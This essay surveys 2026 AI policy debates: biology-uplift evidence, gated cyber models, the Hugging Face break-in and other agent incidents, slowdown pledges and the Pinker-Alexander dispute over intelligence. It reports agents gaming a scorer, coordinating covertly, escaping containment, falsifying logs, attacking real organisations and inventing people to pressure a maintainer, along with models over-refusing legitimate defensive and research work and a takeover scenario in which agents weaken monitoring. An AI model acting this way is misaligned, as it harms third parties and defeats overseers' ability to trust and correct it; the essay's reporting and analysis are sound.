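The public evidence for restricting models' help with biology is much weaker. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a large randomised laboratory trial of a kind that the desk studies of 2024 had not included. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models while attempting laboratory tasks relevant to handling viruses. Of those with models, 5.2% (roughly four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (roughly five) of those without.

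This result counts against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn an amateur into a competent virologist within weeks, but it does not show that they gave no help. The sequence was so hard that almost everyone failed, which made any difference hard to detect. The figures are compatible with the models raising the completion rate by up to about six percentage points, which would nearly double it. The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant.

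How far the result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a more capable chatbot would not have helped them much, and the finding may hold for years. If they could not work out what had gone wrong with an experiment, a model that reasons better or can interpret a photograph of the bench might help a great deal. Amodei had warned in July 2023 about models two to three years away, and the trial took place at the very start of that period. By October 2026, nobody had published an equivalent trial with that year's models.

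The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist already has the practical skills, and might gain more from a model that can fill a gap in specialist knowledge. Anthropic's biology filters are therefore a precaution against a risk that nobody has measured well. That is defensible when the possible harm is enormous, but the filters also block researchers with legitimate questions. Anthropic has been loosening them. It recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and says the protection is just as strong, which suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

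### How long a restriction holds

A company's restrictions on its own model lose most of their value once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall, and by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the cyber lag is counted from 7 April, an open model would match Mythos Preview at hacking between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic was a little more optimistic: in June it expected similar systems to be widely available, including to malicious users, within six to 12 months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June had two months less to prepare than the first partners.

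The lag is an average from the past, and restricting models could lengthen it. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that others do this to Claude on an industrial scale, and that the resulting copies can lack Claude's safeguards. A rival cannot distil a model without access to its answers, but once Anthropic sells a filtered version to the public, the rival can copy whatever the filters let through. The company says its newest protections reduce the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but outsiders cannot check this figure.

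Whether four to seven months is long enough depends mostly on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose a team with early access takes a month and a half to confirm a flaw and write a fix, and that a constant share of the remaining exposed users install it each month. These rates are invented, but the contrast between them is realistic.

| Exposed users who install the fix each month | Protected after 4 months | Protected after 7 months |
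|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 10% | 23% | 44% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% |

Browsers, phones and cloud services update themselves and do at least as well as the first row. Hospital scanners, factory controllers and old home routers are closer to the last row, because an update may mean stopping a production line, or the manufacturer may no longer exist. For this equipment, even seven months of early repairs achieves little. Its owners would do better to spend the time disconnecting it from the internet, keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach, and planning how to work without it. On the same assumptions, a two-week head start like the one Google gave its partners would end before anyone had written the fix, although Google also used those weeks to finish testing Argon.

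Finding flaws faster than people can repair them also has a drawback. Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers know that the flaw exists, and anyone who has not installed the fix is in more danger than before. Axios reports that Anthropic found Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Repairs seem to be lagging. The Vanguard USA relays a report that owners had patched everything GPT-6 Cyber found, but according to The Indian Express, Mozilla had only begun to release its fixes, and OpenAI had sent the Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Maintainers must review such patches before anyone can install them.

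Defenders keep some of their advantage when open models catch up with Mythos Preview, because by then they have a better model. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says that his team found roughly twice as many flaws with Mythos 5.2 as with the previous version, and that each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler flaws. If that is right, a program has a limited stock of serious flaws and defenders can eventually remove most of them. But OpenAI's researchers found 81 more in Firefox the same year Mozilla was working through it with Claude. Firefox also has paid engineers, so most other software is probably in worse condition.

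A head start helps even less in biology. The fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, which is longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models. A few months would not be enough to protect a population, but could be enough to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make dangerous advice harder to act on. If an open-weight model ever gives real help with a biological weapon, restrictions on closed models will have delayed the danger by several months at most. That prospect raises the question of what developers should be allowed to publish, which none of the 2026 restrictions addressed.

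### Defenders outside the vetted group

O'Shei, who teaches mobile development in Paris, objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026) that vetting protects large companies but leaves out the volunteers who maintain the free software those companies depend on. He accepts that restriction buys time and welcomes a head start for some defenders, but worries that independent maintainers will face automated attacks without having had the tools to prepare.

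OpenAI's rules support him. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Daybreak Red, and Blue users face the standard refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. Even approved defenders have complained about models that refuse legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

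The objection has been weaker against Anthropic since October, when volunteers became able to apply for Mythos 5.2 itself. OpenAI says it also spends a significant amount of its computing power on finding and repairing flaws in free software at no charge. This may help volunteers more than access would, because those who maintain a program in the evenings usually lack time to fix flaws, and a tool that finds hundreds more does not give them more time.

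An immediate public release might not have helped the excluded maintainers more. They would have had the tool on the first day, but so would every attacker, who needs to find only one flaw. Restriction keeps the tool from both groups for a while. The maintainers' real complaint is that others used those months to prepare and they could not. The remedy is to approve more people faster.

### Companies as gatekeepers

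Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote their own criteria for access. Anthropic's terms allow it to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the rules don't mention an independent body that could overturn the decision. Several of Anthropic's launch partners have business ties to it, including Amazon and Google, which have invested in it. An impartial committee would probably also have chosen those two companies, because they run much of the world's computing. Their smaller competitors, however, can't know whether it would have chosen them.

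The companies can reply that they are responsible for what their models do, and that someone had to decide before any law existed. Both points are fair, but they justify a temporary arrangement better than a permanent one. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak. As restricted models become necessary for defending a hospital or a bank, a company's refusal to provide access begins to resemble a refusal to supply electricity, and most countries do not let electricity suppliers refuse customers at will.

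Letting a government decide who gets access would solve one problem, but it could leave out organisations in other countries. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time under American export controls, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government approved. A power company in Spain or Kenya may run the same software with the same flaws, but it has no say in the US government's decisions. Naam and others who want many competing systems would take this as support for their view. The 2021 proposal for a neutral board to choose who gets early access would suit 2026 much better than it suited the models of its own time, but no such board exists.

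### Danger as advertising

When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises how powerful the product is. By June, Mythos had received "months of headlines" about its extraordinary capabilities, according to *Behold Mythos!* on deeplearning.ai. Fortune noted that OpenAI was seeking customers for cyber defence while restricting Astra. Language researchers had complained about the same kind of publicity with GPT-2, and the harm feared from that model never came.

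Some of the companies' figures justify the suspicion. Anthropic's main benchmark for finding flaws uses 1,829 flaws that are already public, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws, so the score could partly reflect memory. Anthropic also does not name the security firm that claimed one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model.

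The evidence that the danger is real is nevertheless far stronger than it was for GPT-2. In 2026 a government institute ran its own tests, and software makers have been repairing flaws that they agree are serious. Restricting the models may well have been good publicity for Anthropic and OpenAI, but publicity does not explain why Mozilla rewrote parts of its browser.

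## Summer and autumn 2026: agent incidents and calls to slow down

Vetting customers does not protect against what a model does inside the company that built it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. People in all four camps took the break-in as support for their existing views. Within two months, the heads of the largest American AI companies publicly said that development should slow down, though they have slowed it very little so far.

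### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It gave each agent a program with a known flaw and asked it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI had also given them weaker safeguards than its commercial models have, to find out what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

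Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages in a shared system. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, they needed less than four hours to find a way to cheat that worked on every task. (80,000 Hours gives career advice and has long ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem.) Some agents had read a paper about the test and inferred that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, but hundreds of agents then spent five days looking for ways to fool the scorer. The search, which did not improve their scores, took them onto the internet and into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and copied a limited amount of private data.

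METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a few separate escapes by agents looking for an answer key. Most of the attackers were looking for information about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run an experiment for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show one command while it ran another, mostly in small trials that were fairly easy to spot. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the investigators also found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting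 a person, but none did.

This account has gaps. The investigators looked only at 7 to 13 July. Over the following six days, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and no outsider has examined that episode. The investigators used an OpenAI model to help read the transcripts, and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. Nobody knows why most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

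OpenAI had a chance to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. But the managers who handled a related security failure in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. They accidentally wiped the board when they rebuilt the system, then restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, OpenAI linked them to the attack.

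### Two more disclosures

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor, but Claude had been told in its instructions that they had none.

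The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Early in its written reasoning, it had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet must be simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic draws "cautious optimism" from this, but a single run of the newest model is weak evidence.

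The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a free software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

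| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 1,200 agents, 700 of them in the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Most serious result | Control of a Hugging Face server, some private data taken | Access to several hundred rows of a company's data | No known harm |
| How the tester found out | A security alert, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack | A review of old transcripts | A security alert during the tests |

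The percentages are not comparable. Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for any run in which Claude could have reached the internet, while AISI's runs all came from one evaluation in which it deliberately left internet access open.

### Four readings

Cotra reads the July attack as an early loss of control that felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compares it with the cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test file so that its code would pass. She is measuring the change in agents' behaviour, especially their cooperation, ambition and deceit, rather than in their power. She thinks another change of that size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could draw in newer models and weaken the monitoring until the company relied on systems it no longer controlled. In late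 August she expected agents to be capable of sustaining a hidden operation within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

The estimate "50% of the way" is hard to interpret because nobody has seen the endpoint. The July agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than their employers, and they sometimes wrecked each other's work. But Cotra has good evidence that people might fail to correct a system that goes wrong, which is the premise sceptics find easiest to doubt. OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs about seven weeks before the company understood what was happening. The attempts to falsify logs also support this premise, because people use those logs to find out what an agent did.

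Others blame the engineers. Newport points out that millions of programmers use agents every day with few problems, and says OpenAI removed the restrictions that make this possible because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. Much of the evidence supports him, including the fact that the test was full of tasks no model had solved. Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation is in Anthropic's interest, but it fits what happened, since its models had false information about where they were.

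Poor engineering explains less of what AISI saw. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt implied that the agent could not succeed without going outside the task. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The OpenAI agents were contained, and got out by finding flaws that nobody knew about. Better isolation would have stopped them in July, but it would have to keep improving as the models do.

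The attack showed people who worry mainly about access how dangerous hacking ability has become. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to catch up soon, and anybody could then start such a swarm on purpose. That is a good reason to guard the strongest models, but a rule about customers would have made no difference in July, because no customer could use the model behind most of the attack. AISI concludes that harm can also come from capable agents inside a research laboratory, so the access-control position has to cover what developers do with their own models.

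An essay in the Breakthrough Journal gives the fullest statement of the category-error view. Its two writers, who have spent their careers criticising apocalyptic environmentalism, see little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition". In their account, models trained on human writing used methods that human hackers have used for decades. Training had rewarded the models for cheating that nobody caught, so they cheated, and OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget. The writers compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks, and say that nobody has shown dangerous misalignment in a commercial model with reasonable safeguards. They think the real danger is what people will do with these tools.

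OpenAI's findings support much of their history. Its researchers saw complicated cheating become more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, and they think the agents' habit of messaging each other came from training models to work as a team. Such training would also help explain the behaviour Cotra calls altruism, in which an agent gives up its own score for the group. That would be odd for an agent that cares only about its score, but less so if training has taught it to act as part of a team.

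This history supports the other side just as well. Developers rewarded behavior that differed from what they wanted, and the difference showed up later where nobody was watching, as people who warn of runaway capability have always predicted. The Breakthrough writers reply that "misalignment" is incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. People do use the word loosely, but the first case is misuse and is easy enough to distinguish from the second. The July agents clearly belong to the second, whether or not they had any volition.

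### From a letter to a slogan

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request was more cautious than that of the 2023 pause letter because it did not say when to use those means, but the signatories were harder to dismiss. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Sam Altman called the letter very important, but told reporters at Congress that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration", as Mowshowitz records in *AI #179 Part 2*.

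Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 3 September, announcing a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. A few days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would do the same. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

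*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles to a slowdown: competition at home and with China, the profits at stake, and a president who did not want one. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official quoted in the article, suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by their punctuality and the time since their last crash. A YouGov poll that week found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Some critics suspected that the companies wanted a break from spending so much on computing.

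### What the companies actually paused

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem. In August OpenAI said it had suspended some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI responded in September by pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions, according to Reuters. Its customers had GPT-6.2 by late November.

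These were responses to faults that OpenAI had found, so they were more like product recalls than a slowdown in the AI race. They are still evidence for the sceptics' long-standing claim that people would notice a dangerous system and stop it, since OpenAI did so more than once, at some disadvantage to itself. But OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong, and something went wrong again within a month of its resuming.

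On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. An honest auditor might have caught OpenAI's message board in May. The accord is consistent with Trump's statement a few days earlier that the United States would not be putting on the brakes, because an auditor has no say in how quickly a company trains its next model.

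### Fourteen days

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Smaller experiments continued. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability.

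Outsiders cannot confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical programmer's column, points out that nobody else saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in its October filing for investors. The columnist accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties.

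Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A compulsory wait is meant to slow the feedback loop by setting a minimum time for each round. But a large training run already lasts three months or more, so 14 days adds at most about a sixth to a round. The real effect will be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. A 90-day wait would be much more effective, since it could double the length of a round.

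Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), could hardly find words for how inadequate he thought the offer was. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. If, as he assumes, six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous level, a 14-day delay for each would total 84 days. Even the proposed law would cause a delay of only 12 to 18 months.

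That would not satisfy Eli Lifland either. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks many years of slower progress are needed to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is far shorter, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", and says the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The rest of the dispute between Lifland and Amodei follows from how long they think it would take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei's measures are about the right size if careful work can do it within a year or two, but they barely matter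 if it takes ten.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A speed limit on AI self-improvement matters only if AI is improving itself, and the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic reported in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks it completed.

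Measures of the actual pace of research look much flatter. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no clear rise. In a July study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both sets of results.

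These findings can be reconciled. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would take 74% as long. It would go about 1.35 times as fast, an increase that normal variation over a year could hide. By the same calculation, research would go five times as fast if AI did 80% of the work, and twenty times as fast if it did 95%. These estimates are crude, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and because the tasks left until last are probably the hardest to automate. Even so, the absence of a visible acceleration in 2026 is weak evidence against a later one.

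Chan and colleagues, whose paper on intelligence explosions also came out that September, take roughly this view. Though cautious about the gains so far, they write that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Several of them work for companies trying to bring this about, so they have better data than their critics and also a stake in how people interpret it.

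### Who changed their minds

In 2026, more people changed their view of what to do about AI than changed their view of AI itself. Newport still dismisses superintelligence, but he now wants outside intervention. He said the last straw was hearing Anthropic employees say that their work might kill billions of people. He doesn't believe them, but he no longer trusts people with that belief to behave sensibly.

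Altman moved further toward regulation. In 2025 he opposed government approval of new models, but by the summer of 2026 he was open to compulsory testing before release, as long as it was the right version, and thought independent federal audits made a lot of sense. He told reporters at Congress that AI needed pacing as models became more capable, and that the Hugging Face attack had not really come up in his meetings there. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" in its own report.

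Amodei's position had to change less, since he already feared loss of control. But in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to stop even if competitors went ahead, and in November it delayed a model unilaterally. He can say that a six-week delay is short enough not to lose the race, but for the same reason Häggström and Lifland think it is too short to help.

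## Autumn 2026: whether intelligence is a single quantity

Amodei, Häggström and Lifland disagree about how much to slow AI down, but all three expect it to become far more intelligent than people. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this expectation rests on a confused idea of intelligence. In autumn 2026 he argued about it in public with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*.

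On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. Alexander soon replied that he agreed about debates, but had wanted one because he thought Pinker's writing on AI was dishonourable. Pinker answered on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, notes that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation. Its subtitle, "Smarter at what?", is the question they were really arguing about.

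### Gadgets and elixirs

Pinker complains that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull people, then to clever people, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He called intelligence "a gadget" on a podcast, Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. In a 2022 exchange on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he said that only someone who thinks intelligence is "some all-powerful elixir" would care whether the best self-driving program was also a good baby-sitter.

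Pinker also argues that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment, so any system is limited, however well it reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument about drug trials. The argument would hold even if Pinker were wrong about gadgets.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues that nobody has justified measuring intelligence on a single scale with equal steps. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Both claims assume such a scale.

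### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks his argument needs only common sense. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will become more intelligent than people. He reminds Pinker of a dispute in 2022, when Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 then did the sum easily.

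He also quotes Pinker saying in 2023 that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially". That prediction is harder to call wrong, because it depends on the measure. METR's time horizon has doubled every few months, while the best score on Alexander's preferred index has risen by about 15 points a year.

Alexander's main evidence is that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call g and Pinker himself has defended. Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who in 2024 analysed the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A single factor accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores.

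Alexander expects the remaining unevenness to matter less over time. AI is now better than people at some things and worse at others, but he says that if it keeps improving, it should eventually pass them even at the things it does relatively badly.

Alexander answers the complaint that "intelligence" is too vague a word for this debate by arguing that a word can be vague in close cases and still be perfectly clear in extreme ones. He illustrates this with a parody. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues in 2017, argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size is not a single quantity. A snake is long but only a few inches tall, and a tall thin person is neither bigger nor smaller than a short fat one. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person.

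### What a common factor is

These invented scores, for four models on three tests, show what it means for one number to explain 80% of the variance.

| Model | Translation | Programming | Trivia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 25 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| C | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 75 | 85 |

Suppose you had to guess all twelve scores knowing nothing about the models. Your best guess each time would be 55, the average of the whole table, and the squared errors would add up to 7,450. If you knew each model's average and guessed that score for all of its tests, the total would fall to 1,450, about a fifth as much. One number per model therefore explains about 80% of the variance. Ruan and colleagues applied the same idea with a more flexible method, which lets some tests count for more than others.

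The table supports Alexander's point about extremes. Model D beats the others on every test, so ranking it first doesn't require a definition of intelligence. But even when one factor explains 80% of the variance, a model with a higher average can do worse on a particular test. Model B's average is 20 points higher than model A's, but B is worse at translation. Alexander's claim that the factor explains about 80% of the variance on "any benchmark" is too strong, because the figure describes a whole set of tests and can be much lower for one of them.

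People also chose the tests, and the analysis cannot reveal an ability that all the models lack. Suppose a fourth test asked each model to fold a shirt, and all four models scored zero. The common factor would explain the same share of the variance as before, because identical scores add no variance. This leaves a gap in Alexander's argument about unevenness. A weak ability that is improving will pass the human level if it improves for long enough, but one stuck at zero won't, and the common factor doesn't show which abilities are stuck.

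A common factor also doesn't mean that one mechanism is at work. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a common factor can appear without any general ability, as long as each test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them. If there are 100 small skills and each test uses 60 of them at random, any two tests will share about 36, so people with more of the skills will tend to do better on both. Pinker can therefore accept g in people, and the 80% in machines, and still hold that a mind is a collection of gadgets.

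Some of the correlation probably comes from training compute, much as primary school children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Ruan and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, and within each family of models the common factor rose steadily with compute. That makes the factor look less like a mysterious property of minds, but it hardly weakens Alexander's forecast. If compute raises most abilities together and developers keep adding it, most abilities will keep rising, whatever intelligence is. No analysis of past scores can show how long that can continue.

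A high score is also different from power. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects to the familiar comparison of people facing superintelligence to gorillas facing people. It argues that anyone who uses the comparison must say what the machine could do and explain how that would give it power over people who oppose it. This is a fair demand, and people who hold the runaway-capability position have tried to meet it. Their best evidence so far is hacking. A trivia score adds very little to such an explanation.

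The same essay mentions the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. A model can lack this efficiency and still do well on tasks it has practised. Under Chollet's definition, Pinker's position could still have held if models had improved only on familiar kinds of test. But in 2026 models also made rapid progress on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, a test Chollet created.

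### How Epoch builds its index

Alexander's other piece of evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he calls a sort of IQ number for AI. Epoch AI built it because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra may have few useful tests in common, but the index can compare them through a chain of models in between.

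Epoch gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. It also gives each benchmark a slope, a, for how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once. Psychologists use similar formulas to compare students who sat different exams. Here is what the formula predicts with an invented slope of 0.1.

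| Capability minus difficulty | −40 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Finally, Epoch rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-6 Astra 167.

The index partly addresses the complaint about equal steps. A ten-point difference changes the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. But the zero is arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer, so Astra is not 11% more intelligent than GPT-5. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, spoke of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans. It is hard to know what he could mean by this, for the same reason. His warning about losing control would be just as strong without the number.

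The index is weaker evidence against Pinker than Alexander suggests. Epoch assumes that one number per model is enough, and its formula would produce such a number even if the abilities were only weakly related. Alexander says the results closely match people's impressions of the models, but those impressions come partly from reading about benchmark scores. A better test is whether a model's number predicts its score on a new kind of task that Epoch did not use to calculate that number.

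### When more intelligence stops helping

Someone can accept that intelligence is a quantity and still doubt that having much more of it would help. The political writer Richard Hanania argued early in 2023 that most problems are either so easy or so hard that extra intelligence makes little difference. His example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023), was the problem of how the United States could bring democracy to China. He wrote that a person with an IQ of 120 will have more sensible ideas about this than a person with an IQ of 80, but he wasn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He thought no amount of intelligence would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and move to America.

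In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Hanania warned readers that his confidence was "pretty low". The essay led to an email discussion with Pinker, in which Hanania suggested that long arguments about g had primed people to see intelligence as a single scale for species and machines. Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence* is bolder. It claims there is no AI risk at all, because returns diminish and the smartest people alive are already close to the top of the curve.

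Hanania's observation follows the same pattern as Epoch's formula, in which 20 extra points of capability add about 10 percentage points to the score at either end of the table and 38 in the middle. But someone at the hard end cannot tell how far away the middle is. If an IQ of 160 is no better than 120 at bringing democracy to China, the problem may be impossible, or both people may be far below the level at which ability starts to help.

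Progress can also be rapid despite diminishing returns. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, yet the density kept doubling. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of explosive self-improvement rest on growth assumptions without enough support. The chip figures help his case because they show how much extra effort it took to maintain the same rate, but they don't support the view that progress stops at the human level.

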